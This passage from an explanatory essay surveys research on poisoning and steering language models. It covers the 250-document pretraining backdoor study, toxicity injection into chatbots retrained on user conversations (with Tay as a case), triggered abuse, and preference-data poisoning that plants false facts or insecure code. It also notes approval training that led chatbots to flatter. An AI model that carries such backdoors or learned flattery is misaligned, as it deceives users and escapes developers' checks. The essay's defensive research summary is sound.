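*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) describes earlier work on an attack that doesn't require knowing which bandit algorithm the target runs, and on algorithms designed to resist tampering. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) studies a different family of bandit algorithms. It proves that any attack not designed for one particular algorithm needs a minimum amount of tampering, and gives an attack that achieves this minimum in the long run.

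Jun and colleagues' attacker can change anyone's reward by any amount, whereas a group of readers can only withhold its own clicks, so the logarithm does not show how many people it would take to steer a learner. If the group makes up 10 per cent of a news site's visitors and never clicks on the better article, that article loses about 10 per cent of its clicks and falls behind only if its lead was smaller than that. For ordinary platforms, the more useful lesson is that a learner may take a long time to correct an early underestimate of an option, because it collects little new evidence about options it has stopped choosing.

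### The 250-document study

If no ordinary example carries the signal, ξ is zero, and Hardt and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a group of any size will succeed. This can't be literally true of a real language model, which usually has to be trained on something several times before learning it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured roughly how many times.

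The study concerns *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. The researchers planted documents that each contained ordinary text, then a *trigger* (a word or phrase that a model learns to respond to in a special way), then random gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

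Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, so the largest had over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Planting 100 documents did not make the trigger work, but planting 250 did, about equally well at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

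These results suggest that larger models are less safe, because an attacker needs only the same few hundred documents and has more places to put them as developers collect more text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because the attacker would have to plant more text. The theorem helps explain why dilution made so little difference, since extra ordinary text doesn't counteract the planted documents if none of it contains the trigger.

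In a second experiment, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. Success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had been trained on, not on their share of the training data. The same was true when the researchers planted examples in *fine-tuning*, a later, much smaller stage of training, to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

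One person could write 250 documents, so the finding is worrying for anyone who trains on the open web. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that learns from conversations. The main experiment used pretraining text and a narrow, easily measured behaviour, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

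The trigger also limits the attack. Users who never type it get normal answers, so a random string of characters would influence few strangers. An attacker could choose something people do type, such as a product's name, but ordinary text would also contain it and compete with the planted documents. The study gives no evidence that 250 planted documents would still be enough. Experiments that retrained chatbots on their own conversations provide better figures for how much abuse it takes to change one.

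### Several groups at once

A popular system is likely to attract more than one campaign. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each group could get its chosen label almost every time when it acted alone, but a group's success rate could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted.

Two seemingly unrelated groups came into conflict. They used different characters as signals and wanted different labels, but the software that splits text into pieces for the model treated the two characters as identical. Each group therefore unknowingly trained the model against the other, and one needed almost twice as many members as its rival to succeed. When the groups used two other characters, which the software treated as different, they didn't interfere with each other and even helped each other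 slightly when both were small.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 users who changed their ratings of ten films in a recommender system. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other. A group that promoted films and one that demoted others hindered each other, even though the researchers had picked groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

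The 2025 paper by Battiloro and colleagues adds rival groups to Hardt and colleagues' theorem. For a perfect classifier, the guarantee loses a further amount

o · r/α

where α is now one group's share of the data, r is the combined share of groups with other target labels, and o is the largest fraction of any other group's examples that lands on the first group's signal. If two groups of equal size always use the same signal for different labels, o and r/α are both 1, and neither has any guarantee left. If only a tenth of their examples collide, the loss is at most 10 percentage points.

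Their 2026 paper analyzes several groups of the same size. Groups with the same signal and target count as one large group. Groups whose signals don't overlap don't help each other, so splitting a campaign into four unrelated parts leaves each with a quarter of the strength. Groups that use the same signal for different targets cancel each other's guarantees.

In simulations where four groups of similar size together held 40 per cent of 500,000 records, their average guaranteed success was 97 per cent when they agreed on a label and close to zero when each wanted a different one. The guarantees are minimums, so a group without one can still succeed. When the researchers trained classifiers on altered data, the guarantees failed in only 2 of 120 comparisons, but in over a quarter of the set-ups they were too weak to guarantee any success.

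Conflict between groups offers the public some protection. If a company's supporters and critics both flood a chatbot with messages about the company, both may fail to get what they want. But somebody has to notice the topic and care enough to oppose the first group, and on a rare topic there may be nobody who does.

### What coordination adds

A thousand people who each try to steer a chatbot towards a different obscure claim achieve very little. If each sends one message and other users send ten on each topic, each person accounts for one message in 11, or 9 per cent, of their topic. If all thousand choose the same topic, they account for 99 per cent of the messages on it, even though the total number of messages is the same.

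The 4chan users who targeted Tay chose a poor topic by this standard. Many of them wanted to talk about Hitler, one of the most discussed people on the internet, so their messages would have had to outweigh a great deal of existing text.

A topic that comes up ten times in a million messages is easy for the group to take over because hardly anyone asks about it, but that also means hardly anyone gets the altered answer. The group does better if it can guess which obscure name will soon be in the news, though its advantage may be brief. If 10,000 ordinary messages then arrive on the topic and the developer trains on them together with the group's thousand, the group's share falls from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent.

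A group also needs some organisation to time its messages. Sixty-nine people can't send a learner 69 messages in a row unless they know when to start. If the developer retrains the system periodically, the group would ideally know when the developer collects its data, which companies seldom announce.

People can also find weaknesses together that few would find alone. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of revealing a flaw, a person who makes ten attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If 300 people make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent, and whoever finds the flaw can tell the rest. This is roughly how "repeat after me" spread. Hardt and colleagues note that members can also pool their data to estimate what ordinary users send, and that a larger group gets a better estimate.

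People may not join a shared effort if they can enjoy the results without helping. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the study of this problem to the economist Mancur Olson. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, if joining has a cost c and outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit, a person has a selfish reason to join only when the group's success rate is above c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, the group must succeed more than 40 per cent of the time.

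That is an obstacle for freelancers who want to change how a platform ranks them. It was a much smaller one for Tay's trolls, because they needed only a few minutes to take part and did it for fun. One person with a thousand accounts doesn't face the problem, which is why developers try to limit how much any one account can influence a model. That person doesn't have to agree on a target or a time with anyone else, but is less likely than a thousand people to find a flaw by chance.

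## Experiments with chatbots retrained on their conversations

In the popular story of Tay, some users abused the chatbot, and it then abused others who had not provoked it. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2023) tested a controlled version of this in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They retrained two chatbots on conversations containing a known share of abuse, then counted how often the new versions were abusive. For comparison, they also retrained each chatbot on conversations without abuse.

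### Dialog-based learning

The chatbots learned through *dialog-based learning*, which periodically retrains a chatbot to talk like its users. The developer releases a first version, saves its conversations and cuts them into examples. Each example pairs a user's message with the messages just before it (up to three in this experiment). Training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the user's message a more likely reply to the earlier ones. The developer then releases the new version and repeats the process.

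If the bot says it spent the weekend baking bread and a user asks what kind, the bot's remark becomes the context and the user's question becomes the reply to learn. The next version will be slightly more likely to ask that question when somebody mentions baking.

The developer leaves out examples in which the reply came from the bot, because training a model on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. But then a user's insult to the bot goes into the training data as an example of what to say. A troll wouldn't need a command like "repeat after me", since the developer would discard the bot's echo and keep what the troll had typed.

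Imitating users works better for a chatbot that makes small talk than for an assistant. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BlenderBot 3* that people who treat a bot as an assistant don't want it to treat them as one. Weeks and colleagues cite ChatGPT as a product that learns from its conversations, but OpenAI can train on them without teaching ChatGPT to write like its users.

### The Virginia Tech experiment

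Weeks and colleagues used two models that are tiny by current standards. The first, DD-BART, had 140 million weights. They made it by training a general language model on 13,118 everyday dialogues from websites for English learners. The second was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million weights. Facebook had trained it on dialogues selected to be engaging and to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

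The researchers had other chatbots play the users, because using people would have been expensive and ethically questionable. They generated 24,000 conversations for each model, each ten messages long and starting from a harmless remark. In a chosen share of these, a program posing as a malicious user sent abuse on every one of its turns. The researchers ran five trials for each setting, each time retraining the model on a random half of the examples, and averaged the results.

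They then gave each retrained model 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 toxic ones, and used another program to judge whether the replies were toxic. They had tuned this program to avoid false alarms, and in tests it missed about a third of toxic messages, so the true rates of toxic replies were probably higher than they reported. The table gives the results on harmless prompts for their strongest method, in which the abuse came from a chatbot they had trained to be toxic.

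| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless prompts | BlenderBot, harmless prompts | DD-BART, toxic prompts | BlenderBot, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 9.58% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% | 37.80% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |

With 1 per cent of conversations poisoned, a polite user would get a toxic reply only once or twice in a thousand messages. For DD-BART, tripling the poisoned share from 10 to 30 per cent made toxic replies to harmless prompts more than six times as common.

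The attack was also less effective when the abuse didn't fit the conversation. When the malicious program sent random abusive tweets, poisoning 30 per cent of conversations made only 1.52 per cent of DD-BART's replies to harmless prompts toxic, and 0.56 per cent of BlenderBot's. Weeks and colleagues think relevant abuse is easier for a model to learn because a random tweet has little connection to the message before it.

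Both models learned to be abusive in reply to abuse much more readily than in reply to harmless remarks. This is probably another case of a small group dominating a rare topic. The simulated users were mostly polite, so the malicious program supplied most of the examples of what to say after an insult. Its earlier insults were often still in the context when it sent the next one. But for harmless remarks, the training data contained thousands of polite replies as well as the program's abuse.

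Filters greatly reduced the toxicity, but they worked less well when the attacker adapted the abuse to get past them.

#### Abuse after a trigger

Weeks and colleagues also tried to make the models abusive only after a trigger, which was an uncommon word. When they poisoned 10 per cent of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.82 per cent of harmless prompts that contained the trigger and 1.30 per cent of those that didn't. The same method barely worked on BlenderBot, which gave toxic replies to only 6.48 per cent of prompts with the trigger. More repetitive abuse raised this to 70.58 per cent, but a developer could spot it more easily.

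With only 1 per cent of conversations poisoned, the trigger made 0.10 per cent of DD-BART's replies toxic. That 1 per cent was about 240 abusive examples in each training run, close to the 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger in the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, since the pretraining study taught models to produce gibberish and this one taught them varied insults. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 messages would plant a trigger in any chatbot that learns from its users.

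#### Why BlenderBot resisted better

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted abuse better than DD-BART because it was trained on curated dialogues. A model that has already learned from many examples to answer harmless remarks kindly should change its replies less after the same amount of abuse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because BlenderBot was also nearly three times as large as DD-BART, and the researchers retrained it with different settings and a different chatbot playing its users. A better test would retrain two copies of one model that differed only in whether they had learned from the curated dialogues.

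Curated training also doesn't protect against every kind of harm. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) trained BlenderBot on data in which 10 per cent of the examples showed less obvious harms, such as agreeing with a toxic remark or ignoring signs that someone might hurt themselves. It gave harmful replies to 69.9 per cent of prompts designed to test for these harms, up from 13.1 per cent when the training data contained no such examples.

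### Telling helpful users from trolls

The Virginia Tech experiment treated each conversation separately, but a developer often knows which messages came from the same account. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (formerly Facebook) tested whether this information helps to identify trolls. They trained a classifier, rather than a chatbot, to label messages as safe or unsafe.

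Each simulated user supplied and labelled about ten messages. When everyone labelled honestly, the classifier misclassified 4 per cent of new messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time, the error rate rose to 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

To find the trolls, Ju and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. They tried several ways of using the disagreements, including these three:

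- Discarding each label that the classifier disagreed with cut the error rate to 19 per cent.
- Discarding everything from users with many disagreements cut it only to 23 per cent, because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels.
- Discarding the worst users entirely and the suspicious labels of everyone else cut it to 12 per cent.

The researchers could remove exactly the wrong labels only because they had created the trolls, and doing so gave 8 per cent. The combined method therefore achieved most of the possible improvement. It works because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, so a doubtful message is more suspicious if the same person has sent several others.

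No method helped against what the researchers called gaslight trolls, who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. These trolls raised the error rate to 21 per cent, and the combined method raised it further, to 28 per cent. Ju and colleagues suggest that the methods failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A group that floods a system with one unfamiliar kind of abuse could cause the same problem.

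The simulated training sets had only 200 messages each, to make the task hard enough. The researchers therefore also tried to identify poor messages among 527 that real people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Considering each person's other messages helped there too.

### BlenderBot 3 and the public

Meta had put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. With 175 billion weights, it was more than 400 times the size of the BlenderBot in the Virginia Tech experiment. Shuster and colleagues cited Tay as an example of the trouble hostile users could cause. They planned to keep training BlenderBot 3 on its conversations in large batches, and noted that it was "not updated online".

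Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that Meta had collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They classed about 30 per cent of the participants as adversarial or toxic, a loose category that covered any conversation in which a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages.

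Paid reviewers who read a sample judged 10.3 per cent of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1 per cent of the bot's. Even in the adversarial conversations, the bot's figure was only 2.4 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the users. A chatbot that learned to talk like these users would probably have become ruder.

When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 on all the users' messages, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from about 83 to 79 per cent. Training on all the bot's own messages instead raised the share slightly, to 84.2 per cent. The usual reason for leaving out a bot's replies is that they contain its mistakes, but in this experiment training on the users' messages gave worse results.

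This experiment is better evidence about Tay than a simulation in one respect, because real people supplied the abuse. But it measured the general quality of replies, not how many became abusive. Xu and colleagues also note that users' messages might make poor training data partly because the test concerned the bot's side of the conversation.

A more selective method worked much better. The researchers used judgments from users and paid reviewers to train a model to predict whether people would rate a reply as good. They then trained BlenderBot 3 to produce more replies like those the model rated good and fewer like those it rated bad. They left out examples rated good if they came from users who had sent unsafe messages. After three rounds, reviewers rated 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3's replies to harmless conversations as good, up from 85.3 per cent. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3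 to 0.4 per cent. So a chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, if it isn't simply trained to copy what they say.

The share of trolls also depended on how people heard about the bot. Adversarial conversations were much less common in a small trial before the launch, when Meta found users through advertisements. The launch attracted press and social media attention, and many people then wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. A developer who tests a bot on a group of well-behaved volunteers could badly underestimate how much abuse other users will send it.

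### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Virginia Tech experiment on a current model. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu and colleagues, from the same research group, reran a version in which the attacker tried to evade filters, but they used only the old DD-BART model. With no defence, the model gave toxic replies to 13.76 per cent of harmless prompts and 54.78 per cent of toxic ones, fairly close to the original results of 18.74 and 56.80 per cent. The rerun used the original code and data, so it mainly shows that the result wasn't a fluke of one set of training runs.

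Cheruvu and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had trained to be safe and released in 2023. They trained it on existing collections of dialogue instead of its own conversations with users. Its earlier safety training didn't prevent it from learning abuse. When 30 per cent of the training examples were offensive, it gave toxic replies to 50.8 per cent of toxic prompts, compared with 8.8 per cent when none were.

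But it gave almost no toxic replies to harmless prompts. A small BART model in the same test gave almost none either, so this doesn't show that larger or newer models are safer for polite users. The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiment because of the training examples. Weeks and colleagues had deliberately placed abuse after harmless remarks, while these collections may have contained less abuse of that kind.

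Researchers working on newer models have mostly studied whether conversations can make them better. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on 14,000 real conversations. They used each user's next message as a hint about what had been wrong with the previous reply, rather than training the models to imitate users. Most test scores rose or stayed the same, although one model got worse at hard mathematics and coding problems. These were tests of general ability, so they don't show what a determined group of trolls could do.

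Some developers now screen people as well as messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers dropped users with fewer than three conversations, who revealed too little about themselves, and those with more than 100, many of whom seemed to be programs. They also used a language model to find the users who gave meaningful feedback. The three-conversation minimum would have excluded many people who visited Tay once for a screenshot, though that wasn't its purpose.

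A few experiments come closer to online learning. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, found that four small open models became less safe when they updated their weights on a hostile user's messages. However, the system discarded the changes at the end of each session, so they could not affect anyone else.

### Whether one day of abuse could have changed Tay

In the slides for *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) attributed the Tay incident to dialog-based learning. The slides cite two newspaper articles, and the paper cites Peter Lee's apology, which doesn't describe how Tay was trained. The experiment therefore tests what could have happened if Tay had learned this way.

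There is no evidence that Microsoft retrained Tay during its 16 hours online, so its conversations on 23 March could probably have changed only a later version.

How much Tay's conversations would have changed it depends on what share were abusive, which nobody outside Microsoft knows. At its average rate, Tay would have sent about 24,000 of its 96,000 tweets in the four hours after "repeat after me" became public. If two-fifths of those were replies to trolls, and trolls had been rare before then, about 10 per cent of the day's exchanges would have been abusive. When that share of conversations was poisoned in the experiments, 2.66 to 3.42 per cent of the models' replies to harmless prompts were toxic.

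Even a low rate matters for a bot that tweets as much as Tay did. At those rates, if a retrained Tay had sent another 96,000 tweets, all in reply to harmless messages, about 2,600 to 3,300 of them would have been toxic. Even if only 1 per cent of the first day's conversations had been abusive, the number would have been about 115 to 190, easily enough to make headlines again. People who provoked the bot would have received toxic replies far more often.

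These numbers are probably too high for the dictated abuse. Trolls typed the offensive sentence only after the "repeat after me" command, so a model trained on these exchanges might have connected the abuse mainly with the command, much as it would with a trigger. When Weeks and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of conversations with triggered abuse of the same kind, only 1.30 per cent of DD-BART's replies and 0.34 per cent of BlenderBot's were toxic in response to harmless prompts without the trigger. Abuse that trolls typed in ordinary conversation would have been more likely to spread.

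The experiment also retrained its models only on the new conversations, going through them six times. If Microsoft had mixed one day's conversations into Tay's much larger original training data, the abuse would probably have had less effect on replies to polite users. But Microsoft never disclosed what kind of model Tay was, so it may have been easier to change than either experimental model.

One day of abuse could therefore have made the next version of a chatbot like this noticeably worse, especially towards people who were rude to it, but is much less likely to have made the chatbot abusive towards most people.

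## Experiments with models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot that learns to imitate its users can pick up anything they type. If a developer trains it on ratings instead, users mostly judge text the chatbot wrote, so someone who wants to teach it a falsehood must first get it to state that falsehood.

### How preference training works

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide preference training into four steps:

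1. The developer trains a language model on sample conversations, so that it answers in the right form.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The chatbot answers more prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer likelier.

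In the third step, developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 per cent and a lead of 3 makes it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit people's choices as well as possible.

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

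Outsiders who rate a chatbot's answers influence it differently from those who supply text. Suppose a round of training multiplies the odds of a praised answer by ten. An answer that the chatbot gives half the time will then appear 91 per cent of the time, but one that it gives once in 10,000 replies will appear only about once in 1,000. Few users would see the rare answer and have the chance to praise it.

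A user who wants to praise an answer the chatbot is unlikely to give can prompt for it, since most chatbots will give one if asked. But the praise affects other people only if it also changes what the chatbot says when nobody has asked for that answer.

### What one user could do with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user, who can send prompts and vote answers up or down, can steer a model trained on users' ratings. The attacker's prompts lead the model to choose more or less at random between an ordinary answer and a planted one, and the attacker votes for the planted one.

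The model needs to give the planted answer roughly half the time, because the attacker can't praise an answer that never appears, and training can change little if the answer always appears. The two small models in the study gave the planted answer 47 and 68 per cent of the time. GPT-5 gave it 43 per cent of the time, so users can get a much stronger model to give planted answers too, although the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

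The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. A typical training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. After training, the researchers tested the model with plain questions instead of the attacker's prompts. They either gave it two answers to choose from or let it answer freely.

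| What the attacker planted | Planted answer chosen from two | Planted answer given freely |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No clear effect with up to 2,000 hostile votes |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No clear effect with up to 2,000 hostile votes |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

For the invented animals, the higher figure came from prompts that included the question the attacker wanted to influence. The lower figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent. The votes had changed Zephyr from nearly always rejecting the invented animal to accepting it about half the time.

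When Zephyr answered freely, it reverted to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16 per cent of the time. But when the researchers put the false statements directly into the training data, as praised answers to plain questions, 200 examples were enough for Zephyr to repeat them in 93 per cent of its free answers. An ordinary user's votes therefore had far less influence than writing training examples would.

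The insecure code, which skipped a standard security check when connecting to a website, did carry over to free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model has already learned than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. If so, ratings are better suited to making a chatbot's existing bad habits more common than to teaching it new claims.

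The false news experiments also varied the number of votes. About 100 hostile examples had a statistically significant effect, and when the researchers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary ones, Zephyr still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The number of hostile votes seemed to matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for planted documents, but this result was only for questions with two possible answers.

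The training method made a large difference. With DPO, the planted answers about invented animals appeared in 11 per cent of two-choice questions and 5 per cent of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, which overstates the similarity. With both methods, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would probably have missed the attack.

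A commercial pipeline would differ from this setup in several ways. The researchers used a script to assemble the examples and assign the votes, rather than collecting votes from a live service. They trained small models by adjusting a limited set of added weights. They did not filter out hundreds of similar prompts from one account or combine the votes with other measures of a good answer. Commercial developers may also do part of their training without ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, an attacker has no preference data to corrupt.

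### Attackers with more access

In most earlier studies, the attacker had more control over the data. Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and then picks the more harmful of two answers. The answers come from a model that hasn't yet had safety training, so harmful ones are easy to get.

They simulated this on a public dataset of preferences, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Corrupting 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present. Making the final chatbot harmful required corrupting about 5 per cent, or some 2,100 conversations, though 3 per cent was enough if the developer trained for longer or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

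Rando and Tramèr were surprised that the chatbot was so much harder to corrupt. One reason is that the annotator doesn't directly control the fourth step, when the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that preference training is robust to false ratings because it already has to work when honest annotators disagree.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write the answers as well. They tried to make a chatbot mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They added pairs equal to 1 to 5 per cent of the original data. The reward models then scored the planted kind of answer higher than the one people had originally liked in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. In most of the experiments, one round of training could double how often the chatbot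 gave such answers.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) again found that the share of the data an attacker had to poison depended on the training method. Attacks with a trigger needed only 0.5 per cent of the data under DPO, but at least 4 per cent under PPO, a common way of carrying out the fourth step with a reward model.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Hostile share of the data |
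|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | Usually 10%; about 1% in the most diluted test |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and choices between answers | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the chatbot |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and which one counts as better | 1–5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Part of the preference data | 0.5% with DPO, at least 4% with PPO |

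These attackers had different aims, so the shares can't be used to rank the methods by safety. The studies also disagree about whether the share of hostile examples matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr thought it did, but Hillel and colleagues found the opposite. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed how many invented preferences an attacker must add to enforce a chosen behaviour. According to a later paper, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

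That later paper, by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, suggests a way to reconcile these results. It considers an attacker who can see a whole dataset and reverse chosen preferences in it. For a simple model trained with DPO, each reversal pushes the weights by a fixed amount, so the attacker needs at least

G/(2β)

reversals to reach a target exactly. G is how hard the unaltered training would push the model away from the target, and β is a setting of the training method.

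If honest ratings are unrelated to the target, collecting more of them hardly changes G, and a fixed number of hostile ratings may be enough. If most honest ratings oppose the target, G grows with the dataset, and so does the number of hostile ratings the attacker needs. This may explain part of the disagreement. Rando and Tramèr's attacker wanted harmful answers, while the honest annotators in their data all chose the less harmful ones. In the false news experiment, the honest ratings probably had little to do with the planted headlines.

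### People who misreport what they prefer

A rater can distort a chatbot without wanting to damage it. Someone who sincerely wants longer answers might exaggerate that preference to outweigh everyone else. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains why this can succeed. When standard preference training pools people with different tastes, it works rather like a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters in such an election can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last, even if they quite like that rival.

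In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody else cares about. Suppose two of three raters dislike flattery by one point each and the third likes it by one point. If all three rate honestly, flattering answers score −1 in total. But if flattering answers also tend to contain emoji, which none of the three cares about, the third rater can pretend to value emoji at three points. Flattering answers with emoji then score 2, and the developer trains the chatbot to flatter.

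A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. With k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which is in essence that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can give most people a poor result.

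Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median. If three people report 1, 2 and 3, and the third then exaggerates to 30, the average jumps from 2 to 11 but the median stays at 2. The method is only approximately strategyproof, and it needs varied ratings from every person, which a chatbot company won't have from someone who votes once.

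*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule under which people vote on each choice between two answers and only the direction of the vote counts. In the paper's mathematical model, nobody can gain by exaggerating or lying. But somebody with a thousand accounts could still gain influence by casting a thousand votes.

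This work is mostly theoretical and doesn't show how often people misreport their preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) warns that paid workers may misreport to gain influence or money, and that many methods for combining ratings assume honesty. The music listeners who pressed "like" on songs they disliked are better evidence of misreporting by ordinary users, although most of them wanted to change only their own recommendations.

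### What real feedback looks like

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the public's reactions to its chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, and about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 per cent so that there would be enough to learn from. They combined its score with helpfulness and safety scores from reward models based on expert annotators' choices. In live tests, giving the hearts a small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight increased it by 28 per cent. As with GPT-4o's flattery, training on approval favoured a pleasant manner. The chatbot began to add affectionate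 sign-offs, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

Users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was appropriate. Han and colleagues tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour, but this helped only slightly. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety score to counteract them.

People also give feedback in words. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In two larger samples, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised chatbots for answering improper requests. Software that sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither was right only about 55 per cent of the time, so a developer who relies on it introduces errors.

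Training on this praise and criticism with KTO, the method used for most of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, gave mixed results. One small model's score on a set of difficult questions fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, while another model improved on easier questions. If sincere reactions alone can make a model worse, a developer can't treat a bad result as a sign of an attack.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges often fail to detect its benefit. They asked models to revise answers that users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases when it was shown the complaint and in 70 per cent when it was not. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem,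 an automatic judge chose that revision 34 to 54 per cent of the time.

The success rates are approximate, because the software that measured them on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The study also used the content of complaints, which carries more information than a thumbs-down, but only 47.9 per cent of the feedback seemed relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was more like asking for a pasta recipe and then complaining that it wasn't vegan. A shared model that learned from such complaints would impose some people's tastes on others, even if nobody intended it.

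### Whether noise and volume dilute a small group

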